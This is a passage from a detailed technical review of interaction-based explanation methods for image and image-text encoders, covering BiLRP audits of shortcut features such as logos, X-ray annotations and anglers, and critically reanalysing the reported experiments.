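| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | SigLIP-2 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The FIxLIP paper says that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP, and smaller models more faithfully than larger ones. But pointing-game scores also depend on the encoder, so SigLIP-2 may score higher because it separates the four objects better. Comparing FIxLIP's predictions for masked inputs with each encoder's actual scores would measure faithfulness on its own.

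Among the smallest models, the patch grid may also explain part of SigLIP-2's advantage over CLIP. CLIP's ViT-B/32 divides the image into 7 by 7 patches, so if the four photographs have equal size, the 13 patches in the middle row and column each contain parts of at least two of them. SigLIP-2's version takes a larger image and has 8 by 8 patches, which line up with the photographs exactly. The grid doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the three ViT-B/16 encoders all have 14 by 14 patches and SigLIP-2 still leads CLIP by about 0.05. Among the ViT-L/16 encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP-2 are almost equal.

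### Phrases as units in medical captions

Token-level explanations are a poor fit for medical captions because tokenizers break up rare terms. In the caption "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the term "saddle embolus" (a blood clot lodged where an artery divides) is split into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) extend FIxLIP to hide or show whole phrases in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*. Their method, ParseFIxLIP, parses the caption's grammar and merges each head word with its modifiers, so "saddle embolus" becomes a single feature. They applied it to BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for biomedical images, using radiology images and captions from the ROCOv2 dataset.

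On 128 captions of fewer than ten words, the phrase-level explanations predicted the ranking of masked inputs with a median correlation close to 0.9. The area between the insertion and deletion curves was 0.79 for phrases and 0.73 for tokens, a small difference given the standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34. For captions of more than 30 words, grouping reduced more than 70 features to fewer than 15. The fit after grouping had a much higher adjusted R², which is the share of variation in the scores that the fit explains, with a penalty for the number of coefficients. For two captions, the token-level fit had a negative adjusted R².

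Part of this improvement comes from the set-up, because the phrase-level fit never has to predict the score of a caption with half a term missing. It therefore approximates an easier function with fewer coefficients. On the long captions, tokens did slightly better than phrases on the insertion and deletion curves. Rymarski and colleagues believe that the token-level explanation was following the model's scattered reaction to adverbs and background noise. If the model does react to them, though, a faithful explanation should include that reaction. It makes sense to use phrases because they are easier for a doctor to read, with a token-level check when the result is surprising.

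The individual cases are more informative about BiomedCLIP itself. Turning a scan of a liver abscess upside down lowered its similarity to the caption from 0.4587 to 0.3061. The interactions moved away from the anatomy, and the numbers printed on the image became the main contributor. In a breast image with a nodule, the model distinguished left from right, probably by the position of the breast in the picture, but the arrow pointing at the nodule contributed more than the nodule did.

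Rymarski and colleagues conclude that the model often "cheats" by using such annotations. A handful of images is too few to support "often", and the match is not always a fault. If a caption contains the word "arrow", the model is right to match it with an arrow in the image. Matching an arrow with "nodule" is worrying, because a new, unannotated scan won't have an arrow.

### Predicting where people look

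*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applies integrated Jacobians to a question about human gaze. In a well-known 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed participants a scene with a boy, a cake and some toys while playing them a sentence. After "the boy will eat", people tended to look at the cake before they heard the word "cake". After "the boy will move", they looked at the various things he could move.

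Shankar and colleagues ran the 18 original scenes, each with both sentences, through four CLIP models. For each point in the sentence, they summed the attributions of all the words so far, set negative values to zero, and scaled the rest to add up to one. They then took the share that fell on the target object, here the cake, and subtracted the average share of the other objects.

Before the target's name, this lead was larger after a verb like "eat" than after one like "move" in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.32 (0.267 across the models, *p* < 0.001). At the name itself, the difference shrank to 0.033, which is not distinguishable from zero. A baseline that used only CLIP's text encoder to compare the sentence with the objects' names showed a weak trend in the same direction (*p* = 0.081). So the models reproduce the pattern in the original experiment, although nobody trained them to predict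 the next word. The study does not compare the attributions with records of individual eye movements.

Some of Shankar and colleagues' choices may have helped their results. They tried several ways of handling negative values and kept the one that worked best, and they dropped a fifth model because it gave the target a negative value as soon as the verb appeared. They also regard negative attributions as generally unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with Moeller and colleagues' reading of them as penalties for mismatches.

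Another problem is that the models received the complete sentence, including "cake". The researchers relied on the fact that each token in CLIP's text encoder can attend only to earlier ones, which does keep "cake" out of the vector for "eat". But the attribution to "eat" also depends on how the end marker uses that vector, and the end marker comes after "cake". Both versions of a sentence end with the same object, so the object can't produce the effect alone, but it could strengthen it. Cutting the sentence off after "eat the" and recomputing the attributions would show whether it does.

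Shankar and colleagues point out that the effect may come from a fixed association between "eat" and cakes, learned from captions, rather than a prediction from the whole sentence. To distinguish these explanations, they propose using scenes with two edible objects, only one of which is strongly associated with eating. The same kind of association would explain why "racket" matches a tennis court. In the gaze study, such an association counts as a success because people make it too.

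## Auditing pretrained image encoders for Clever Hans strategies

People often use CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder, to compare images or to provide input for a classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out which image features these comparisons depend on, in CLIP and in three other encoders trained without class labels. Their study appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. Researchers had already used BiLRP to show that a corner flag accounted for part of VGG-16's apparent invariance to movement, and this study applied the method to encoders that other people were building on.

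### Models, data and procedure

All the networks are versions of ResNet-50, including a supervised one for comparison.

| Encoder | Training images | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million images with text from the internet | Matching an image with its text |
| PubMedCLIP | CLIP's, then radiology images with captions | Matching an image with its caption |
| SimCLR | Not stated, probably ImageNet | Matching two distorted views of an image |
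| Barlow Twins | Not stated, probably ImageNet | The same, with uncorrelated coordinates |
| Supervised baseline | ImageNet | Predicting the class label |

The SimCLR and Barlow Twins weights come from the vissl software library. The original papers on both methods used ImageNet, so these weights were probably trained on it too.

The X-rays come from two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 chest scans from 1992 to 2015, all of patients without COVID-19. A GitHub collection, assembled from many sources during the pandemic, supplied 342 scans of COVID-19 patients and 193 other scans. The photographs come from ImageNet's eight classes of truck and 16 classes of fish.

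To repeat the audit on another encoder:

1. Resize the images to 224 by 224 pixels and choose two of the same class, such as two COVID-positive scans.
2. Compute both embeddings and their dot product, without scaling the embeddings to length one.
3. Compute the BiLRP matrix from the two images' LRP heatmaps for all embedding coordinates.
4. Draw the matrix as lines between patches, leaving out values near zero.
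5. Decide whether the connected patches show anything relevant to the class.

A standard ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, so step 3 takes 4,096 backward passes per pair. CLIP's ResNet-50 ends with an attention layer, and Kauffmann and colleagues describe no special rule for it. Anyone repeating the audit should therefore compare each heatmap's total with the value of its coordinate before interpreting the CLIP drawings.

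### What the encoders matched

The similarity PubMedCLIP assigned to pairs of COVID-positive scans came from text-like annotations on both images, not from the lungs. The preprint's supplement shows the same for pairs of COVID-negative scans. The annotations vary in type and position within the GitHub collection but are much more uniform in the NIH one. The encoder therefore seems to match annotations in general, whether or not a patient has COVID-19.

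In two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP matched a textual logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. The new finding was that lettering can account for the similarity of two photographs when no caption is involved. Supervised classifiers were already known to rely on logos in this class, from earlier work that Kauffmann and colleagues cite. Radford and colleagues had noticed CLIP's ability to read early in its development, and a linear classifier on its embeddings could tell positive from negative film reviews in pictures of sentences with 80.5% accuracy.

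Third, all the encoders trained without class labels matched the people in photographs of fish such as the coho, a salmon that anglers often hold up for the camera.

| Encoder | Two garbage trucks | Two photographs of coho |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | The logo | The person, mainly the face |
| SimCLR | The truck | The person, mainly the body |
| Barlow Twins | The truck | The person, mainly the body |
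| Supervised baseline | The truck, with parts mixed up | The fish |

"Parts mixed up" means that the supervised network connected wheels with roofs. Kauffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the network overfits to the classes, matching whatever belongs to a truck without distinguishing its parts. So even the encoder with the most relevant matches did not compare the trucks as a person would.

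Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder that ignored people would be useless for many purposes, so matching two anglers is not itself a mistake. They are concerned that the fish contributed so little. But they overstate the problem when they describe the encoders as unresponsive to fish features. Linear classifiers trained on these embeddings chose the correct fish class out of 16 more than 80% of the time. No one could do that from the people alone, who are absent from many of the photographs, so the embeddings must hold some information about the fish or their surroundings. That information may contribute little to the dot product, or it may contribute through many weak pairs, which step 4 removes from the drawing.

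The published drawings establish that these strategies exist in these encoders, but they cover only a handful of pairs, and the preprint gives neither a rule for choosing the pairs nor a count of how often each match occurs. The evidence that the strategies matter beyond a few pairs comes from separate tests, in which classifiers built on the encoders lost accuracy when the logo or the person no longer indicated the class.

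### How training could amplify some features and suppress others

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives. Lettering and faces help CLIP match an image to its text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise two crops of the same image, and they can use any conspicuous feature that appears in both. Training strengthens the features that help with the task and weakens the rest in the embedding.

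Random cropping would weaken the influence of a logo in a corner because few crops include it. If square crops with half the width and height of the image are placed at random, every crop contains the image's centre, but a point one tenth of the way in from the left and bottom edges falls inside a crop only one time in 25, and inside both crops of a pair only one time in 625. Crops of other sizes favour the centre too. A logo in the corner therefore almost never helps to match two views, which agrees with the supplement's suggestion that SimCLR and Barlow Twins suppress the logo because it is off-centre. These two encoders should then start to match the logo if it is moved to the middle of both trucks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

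Cropping explains less well why the encoder relies on the people in the fish photographs, because an angler usually holds the fish near the middle of the picture too. But the person is often larger than the fish, so more crops contain part of them, and their clothing may distinguish one photograph from another better than a grey fish does.

Once a model can solve its training task with one feature, it may stop learning others, even those plainly visible in the data. Chen (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested this on artificial datasets with two competing sets of features, controlling the amount of each. In contrastive training, a few bits of an easily learned feature shared by both views could suppress the other set, or even prevent the model from learning it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) adds that the choice of matching and non-matching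 pairs changes which features an encoder learns.

Neither result transfers directly to Barlow Twins, which has no non-matching pairs. But Barlow Twins still matched people much as SimCLR did, so the cause is more likely to be the distorted views that both methods use than SimCLR's comparison with other images.

### Is the objective the cause, or the training data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans strategies in encoders trained without labels come more from the learning algorithm than from the data. Cleaning the data should help if the data are the cause, but if the learning objective is the cause, training on a cleaner dataset may produce the same strategies again.

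The fish photographs are the study's better comparison. Assuming that SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network were all trained on ImageNet, they saw the same images but had different training objectives. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the people in the photographs, while the supervised network matched the fish, which is evidence that the objective caused the difference. This result is partly to be expected, because the supervised network's labels included the fish species.

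No such comparison is possible for the logo, because CLIP differs from SimCLR and Barlow Twins in both objective and data. Three other studies changed one while keeping the other roughly fixed. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. DINO, like SimCLR, learns from distorted views without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with DINO's successor, DINOv2, on 2 billion web images, then trained DINOv2 on subsets with more text in the images. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) kept CLIP's objective and trained it on images without detectable text.

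| Study | What differed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Objective | Answers to questions about text in pictures | CLIP 47.5%, DINO 40.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | Objective | Answers about text and charts | CLIP 36.1%, DINOv2 26.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | Images, without captions | The same | All images 26.8%, images with text 33.2%, charts and documents 40.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Images, with captions | Similarity of a word to a picture of that word | Unfiltered images 0.268, images without text 0.163 |

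The first two rows point to the objective, since training with captions on the same images produced an encoder that was better for reading text. The last two point to the data. DINOv2 was trained without captions, yet it overtook CLIP when its training images were mostly charts, tables and documents. Training with CLIP's objective on images without detectable text produced an encoder that was much worse for reading. This last comparison is the roughest because Lin and colleagues also selected their images for quality and a high CLIP score, though the two sets are similar in size, at 100 million and 128 million pairs.

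The results are consistent with each other if the training objective and the data act together. Reading the text in an image helps CLIP find the right caption only if captions repeat that text, and they often do. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs, Lin and colleagues detected text in 55% of the images, and in a third of all pairs the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. When they painted over the text, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they painted over areas of similar shape elsewhere. LAION's makers had used CLIP to select the pairs, so images with text that CLIP can read are overrepresented. OpenAI has not published CLIP's own training data, so nobody outside the company can count the repeated words there.

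The claim that the data matter less than the algorithm is therefore not well supported for logos. It is better supported for the people in the fish photographs. None of these experiments separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm on CLIP's preference for faces.

The question-answering tests also don't show how much text affects similarity. In these tests, a language model learns to extract what it needs from the encoder's output, and it may be able to use text that contributes little to the dot product of two images. Liu and colleagues examined similarity more directly in another experiment, where they looked for image pairs with a cosine above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or a piece of text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours and style. But the experiment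 did not attribute the scores to image regions. Running BiLRP on these two encoders, with the garbage trucks as input, would test the explanation directly, because the encoders differ only in their objective.

BIFOLD attributes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text to CLIP, the model it started from. This is plausible, but PubMedCLIP also learned from radiology captions, which could have strengthened or weakened that reliance. BiLRP drawings for the original CLIP on the same X-rays would show which effect the captions had, but the preprint doesn't include them.

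### What the audit needed

BiLRP did not require a classifier, labels for the annotations, a detector for logos or a record of which hospital or website an X-ray came from. This is an advantage because someone who downloads an encoder seldom knows what artifacts to look for.

Kauffmann and colleagues did use labels to choose the pairs, however. They paired COVID-positive scans, and in the supplement they also took both scans of a pair from the same collection. They needed the diagnosis to say that the encoder was right for the wrong reason, since "right" here means that the two patients share a disease. An auditor without labels can still see that two annotations match, but not whether the similarity score agrees with the diagnosis.

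Step 5 needs a person who knows the subject. Anyone can see that a logo is not part of a truck, but a bright line in an X-ray could be a drainage tube, a rib or a scratch on the film, and it takes a radiologist to say which of these matters for the diagnosis. The person also has to notice a pattern across drawings, and may miss an artifact that looks natural. For example, if hospitals with many COVID-19 patients had used scanners with slightly softer contrast, lines between the lungs would look like a correct match even if the model relied on the contrast.

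Kauffmann and colleagues compared BiLRP with t-SNE, a method that places embeddings on a flat map so that similar ones end up close together. The map has no labels, so the user has to colour the points by some property and see whether the colours separate. For the trucks, they pasted a logo into a copy of every photograph and coloured the points by its presence. CLIP's embeddings formed distinct clusters with and without the logo, while those of the other encoders did not. This is strong evidence because each photograph differed from its copy only in the logo, but the researchers could run the test only because they already suspected the logo.

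The other two maps are harder to interpret. The X-rays clustered more by collection than by diagnosis, which could reflect the annotations or any other difference between the collections. For the fish, the researchers used an object detector to find the photographs with people, and these lay close together for every encoder. But people appear mainly in a few of the classes, such as coho, tench and sturgeon, so an encoder that sorted the photographs only by species would produce a similar map. BiLRP can show whether the similarity comes from the people or the fish, and for the supervised network it connected the fish.

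In an audit, BiLRP can first point to a possible artifact from a few pairs of images, and a t-SNE map can then show whether that artifact affects how a whole collection is arranged. Inserting the artifact into images, as with the logo, makes the map far more informative than colouring existing images on it.

### Newer encoders

Searches of preprints turned up no BiLRP audit of DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or any encoder for pathology slides, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Such an audit is computationally feasible. The largest DINOv2 model has 1,536-coordinate embeddings, so each pair of images would take 3,072 backward passes, fewer than for a ResNet-50. LRP rules also exist for vision transformers, and Nishankar and colleagues have applied them to the similarity of two views in a self-supervised encoder, though only to produce heatmaps.

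The closest pairwise studies compare images with text. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues applied FIxLIP to CLIP and SigLIP-2, and Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli tested the metagame on SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2, a more recent CLIP-type model. Both evaluated the explanations with a pointing game, which can't expose this kind of shortcut because it counts a match as correct if it falls anywhere in the right photograph. In the metagame study, the photographs for the word "fish" show tench, another species that people like to be photographed with, so matching "fish" with the angler would count as fully correct. The closest thing to a replication is Rymarski and colleagues' work on BiomedCLIP, where printed numbers and arrows contributed to the similarity between medical images and their captions. It agrees with the PubMedCLIP finding using a different encoder and method, but also rests on a few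 images.

Studies of single images suggest that the contrast between caption-trained encoders and the rest may not last. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which looks for features that several encoders share, also found some specific to SigLIP that respond to both an object and its written name, while those specific to DINOv2 responded to depth and perspective. These findings fit the contrast, but the DINOv3 results that Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* do not. They wrote each of 1,561 real and invented words on 96 photographs, subtracted the embedding of the same photograph with scrambled lettering, and averaged the differences to get a vector for each word. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name for 60% of countries. The figure was 55% for a small CLIP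 model and 0% for the largest DINOv2 model.

DINOv3 was trained without captions, so an auditor can no longer assume that an encoder trained only on images will ignore a logo. The result depends on model size, since the same test gave 12% for a smaller DINOv3 model and zero for the smallest. Subtracting the scrambled version removes the rest of the picture and isolates the effect of the lettering, so the test shows that DINOv3 encodes what words mean. It doesn't measure how much a shared word adds to the similarity of two photographs. To measure that for a given pair of truck photographs, an auditor could remove the logo from each and compute the four-term expression.

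In pathology, researchers have measured a known artifact instead of searching for unknown ones. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and an encoder may group slides by hospital instead of by disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten encoders it tested strongly represent the medical centre. Its robustness index compares how often a slide's nearest neighbours share its biological class with how often they share its centre. Biology outweighed the centre in only one encoder, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) identifies that encoder as Virchow2 and reports that a later evaluation by Kömen and colleagues found none of 20 encoders fully robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes that evaluation's benchmark as covering 28 biological classes from 34 centres.

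These results show a shortcut at least as widespread as the one in PubMedCLIP, but computing the index requires knowing which centre each slide came from, and the index doesn't show what the matching slides have in common. BiLRP doesn't require knowing the centres, but it may be poorly suited to this artifact. A stain colours the whole slide, so the similarity it causes would probably be spread over thousands of weak patch pairs, which the usual drawing leaves out. The full matrix would include them, but a high value for two patches would not show whether they matched because of their shade of pink or the shape of their cells.

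## Confirming that a suspected shortcut causes errors

A classifier trained on the embeddings may ignore the logos, X-ray annotations and anglers that BiLRP connected, so these features don't necessarily cause errors. To find out whether they do, Kauffmann and colleagues built classifiers on the encoders and tested them on images chosen or edited for the purpose. The figures below come from their preprint.

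### Why a highlighted feature is only a suspect

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, and in the last setting none did. They made heatmaps with five methods, two of them versions of LRP, for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether a network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance.

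The confounded and balanced networks differed in performance, measured as the probability of ranking a dog picture and a cat picture in the right order (0.5 for guessing). The confounded networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored 0.89 in both cases.

The study overstates its case a little. It ignored the signs of the attributions, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it looked the same. A balanced network may also actually use the watermark, to correct for the brightness it adds. Clark and colleagues question the usual reading of the horse classifier's heatmaps too, but the researchers who studied that classifier had also cut the tag out and pasted it onto a car. Still, BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps, so it could have the same weakness, and a line between two logos is a reason to test the suspected shortcut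 with an experiment.

### From a similarity score to a classifier's decision

For the X-rays, Kauffmann and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weight vector is a weighted sum of training embeddings. With *f* as the encoder, its output is therefore

$$F(x)=w\cdot f(x)+\theta=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle f(x), f(x_i)\rangle+\theta$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* are the training images and *θ* is a constant. The weight *α<sub>i</sub>* is positive for COVID-positive scans, negative for the others, and zero for scans that the classifier gets right with room to spare. Each term contains a similarity score of the kind that BiLRP explains.

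The truck and fish classifiers were also linear but were trained with a softmax, and the preprint doesn't give the sum for them. Each training step still changes a class's weight vector by a weighted sum of training embeddings, so the final score has the same form if the weights start at zero. If they start at random values, part of the starting vector may remain.

Suppose that pasting a logo into a photograph raises its similarity by 2 to every training image with such a logo, and changes no other similarity. Let the "garbage truck" score depend on 20 garbage trucks with *α* = 0.1 and 20 other trucks with *α* = −0.1. If 8 of the garbage trucks and 1 of the others have the logo, the score rises by

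$$0.1\times 8\times 2-0.1\times 1\times 2=1.4$$

If 8 trucks in each group have the logo, the two effects cancel and the score stays the same. The encoder matches logos equally strongly in both cases, but only the first classifier learned to associate them with garbage trucks.

Multiplying the BiLRP matrix of *x* with each training image by the same weight *α<sub>i</sub>* and adding the results gives a pairwise explanation of the classifier's score, apart from *θ*. If the heatmaps preserve relevance, the row totals of this combined matrix equal the classifier's ordinary LRP heatmap, computed with unmodified weights in the last layer. Kauffmann and colleagues computed such LRP heatmaps, and those for the CLIP-based classifier highlighted the logo in the lower left corner. They did not compute the combined matrix, which would have shown which training images give the logo its influence.

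### Inserting the logo

The truck test set has 400 photographs, 50 for each of eight classes. Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a logo similar to the one in the garbage truck class into every photograph and tested the classifiers again.

| Encoder | Original | With logo | Change in correct photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | −18 |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | −1 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 |
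| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | −2 |

In the preprint's supplement, CLIP scores 86.6% on the original photographs according to the text but 85.0% according to the table. The table must be right, because 86.6% of the 400 photographs would be 346.4 photographs. CLIP is also the worst performer on the photographs with logos in the text, but it comes second in the table.

With the logo, the CLIP-based classifier made 78 errors, and in 43 of them (55.1%) it predicted "garbage truck". For the other encoders, less than 15% of errors were predictions of that class. All the classifiers saw the same edited photographs, so general damage to the images can't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a net loss of 18 correct classifications would be unremarkable only if more than 84, over a fifth of the test set, had switched between right and wrong. The average loss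 understates the effect, since 50 of the photographs do show garbage trucks and the logo should help with those. If so, the loss on the other 350 is at least 5.1 points.

The CLIP-based classifier already made 60 errors on the original photographs, and the preprint doesn't break these down by predicted class. Some may also have been "garbage truck", so the logo didn't necessarily cause all 43 of the "garbage truck" errors. The experiment also lacks a control for the pasting. A patch of the same size and contrast but without letters would show whether CLIP reacts to the lettering or to any foreign object in the corner.

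*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) tests ImageNet classifiers more strictly by checking whether the misleading feature alone is enough to trigger the class. For the logo, this would mean pasting it into photographs that contain no truck. Pasting it onto a moving van may only change a decision that was already close.

### Removing the features that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the suspicion by removing, from an early layer of CLIP, the feature maps that respond most to text. The last column shows how many more photographs the classifier got wrong with the logo than without it.

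| Maps removed | Original | With logo | Photographs lost to the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |

After 20 maps were removed, the logo no longer affected the classifier's predictions, but the classifier got 15 fewer of the original photographs right. This drop is unsurprising because the layer has only 64 maps in OpenAI's ResNet-50.

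The preprint's main table reports the result of removing five maps but gives no rule for choosing that number. If the researchers chose it by looking at these test results, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated. The choice matters little here, because removing a single map already recovers 13 of the 18 photographs, and removing five works about as well as removing ten. Someone who repeats the procedure should still choose the number on separate photographs. *Association Restoration Test* (2026), which examines whether methods for unlearning shortcuts really remove them, fits on held-out training data and uses the test set only once.

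A comparison with randomly chosen maps would make the result more convincing. The researchers also appear to have trained a new classifier on each pruned encoder, so they would need to test the original classifier on the pruned encoder to show how it performs without those maps.

An encoder may still contain the shortcut information after accuracy recovers. On the benchmarks in *Association Restoration Test*, some methods reduced shortcut-driven mistakes, but simple classifiers could generally still detect the shortcut from the features. The same check would be easy to run on the pruned CLIP by training a linear classifier to detect the logo from its embeddings. If the logo classifier succeeds, the truck classifier may still be safe, but the next classifier trained on the encoder could learn the shortcut again. If it fails, the encoder may have become less useful for finding shop signs. The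 preprint tests the pruned encoder only on trucks.

### Comparing subgroups of X-rays

The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on positive scans and its accuracy on negative ones. The errors were distributed very unevenly between the two collections:

| Source | Positive scans | Negative scans | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
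| NIH | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| GitHub | 70 | 25 | 10 |

The 40% false positive rate on the GitHub scans therefore comes from only ten images, so the true rate could be from about 23% to 59%. The true rate on the NIH scans could be as high as 8%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

Every positive scan came from GitHub. A classifier that called all GitHub scans positive and all NIH scans negative would find all 70 positives and correctly reject 45 of the 70 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. The real classifier scored only 6.5 points higher than this rule, which uses no information about the lungs. The rule worked even better on the training set, where it was correct for 94% of the scans. But the classifier had learned more than the source, because its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans alone was 75.2%, whereas the rule would score 50%.

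DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, write that merging separate positive and negative datasets produces "near worst-case confounding". Any difference between the datasets can then serve as a shortcut, not just annotations. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each scan, which removed most of the lungs, and trained a network to recognise which dataset the scan came from. Given one scan from NIH and one from an earlier version of the GitHub collection, the network ranked them in the right order with a probability of 0.92 to 0.93. The visible margin contains annotations, but also shoulders, image borders and differences in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the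 intrinsic shortcuts*, show that contrast and sharpness can themselves be shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

Lung disease could also explain the extra false alarms. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) describes the GitHub collection, which includes many patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Their scans are harder to tell from COVID-19 scans than healthy scans are, so a classifier might make more false alarms on them even if it ignored all annotations.

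Kauffmann and colleagues give a more specific explanation. In their LRP heatmaps, evidence against COVID-19 came largely from annotations in the upper right corner. The annotations on the GitHub negatives do not coincide with those on the NIH negatives, so the GitHub negatives lack that evidence. Anyone with the classifier can test this explanation. If it is right, pasting an NIH-style mark into the upper right corner of the ten misclassified scans should turn some of them negative, and painting over the annotations on GitHub positives should lower their scores. The preprint reports neither experiment, so text remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the false positives. Testing on scans from another hospital might not confirm it either, because, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn, the same shortcut may work there too.

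This comparison was possible only because the source of each scan was known. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for subgroups without using such records. They clustered 22,281 test X-rays using image features and the predictions of a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for groups based on recorded data such as age or the direction of the X-ray beam. Some of the wider range results from the method itself, because clustering by predictions tends to produce groups like the worst one, which consisted almost entirely of scans that the model had called positive. The method is therefore better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

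### People in fish photographs

For the fish, Kauffmann and colleagues compared accuracy on test photographs with and without people.

| Encoder | All photographs | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised baseline | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The researchers point to the drops in accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. But accuracy on a whole test set normally lies between the accuracies on its two parts, and here accuracy on both parts is lower than on the whole set for every encoder. This is probably because of how the classes were weighted. People appear mostly with a few species, so the researchers gave each class with more than ten photographs containing people the weight of ten. A drop from the first column to the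 second therefore reflects both the presence of people and a different balance of species.

Comparing the last two columns is fairer. By this measure, SimCLR does no worse on photographs with people, while Barlow Twins does 5.5 points worse. The species still differ between the two columns, but the supervised baseline roughly indicates how difficult each set is. It did 2.3 points better with people than without, so relative to it Barlow Twins lost 7.8 points, SimCLR 2.1 and CLIP 1.0. The preprint doesn't give the number of photographs with people, but it can be at most 160, because there are sixteen classes, each with a weight of at most ten. A simple sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The result for Barlow Twins is therefore suggestive, and the one for SimCLR is compatible with no effect.

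The types of error are more informative. Six classes contain the most people: barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray. In the photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of these six, compared with 55.4% for the supervised baseline. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives the following, provided that both use the same weights:

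| Encoder | Wrongly assigned to the six classes | Wrongly assigned to another class |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | more than 15.0% | less than 6.4% |
| Barlow Twins | more than 17.1% | less than 7.3% |
| Supervised baseline | 8.8% | 7.0% |

Errors involving the other ten classes are about equally common for all three encoders. Nearly all the additional errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins are images wrongly assigned to the classes where people are common, as we would expect if the classifiers treated a person as evidence of those species. This supports the suspicion about SimCLR too, although its overall accuracy did not.

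The remaining alternative is that the two encoders are worse at telling a coho from a tench, with or without an angler. The same breakdown for photographs without people would help to test this, and so would an intervention like the one for the logo. If the angler causes the errors, replacing the angler with water and riverbank should correct many of them, and adding an angler to a photograph of an eel should produce new ones.

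### A checklist

1. Explain control pairs as well as the pairs that raised the suspicion. For the logo, these would include a fire engine and a garbage truck with the same logo, and two garbage trucks without one. If the second pair scores as high as two garbage trucks with logos, the logo may be a minor part of the match.
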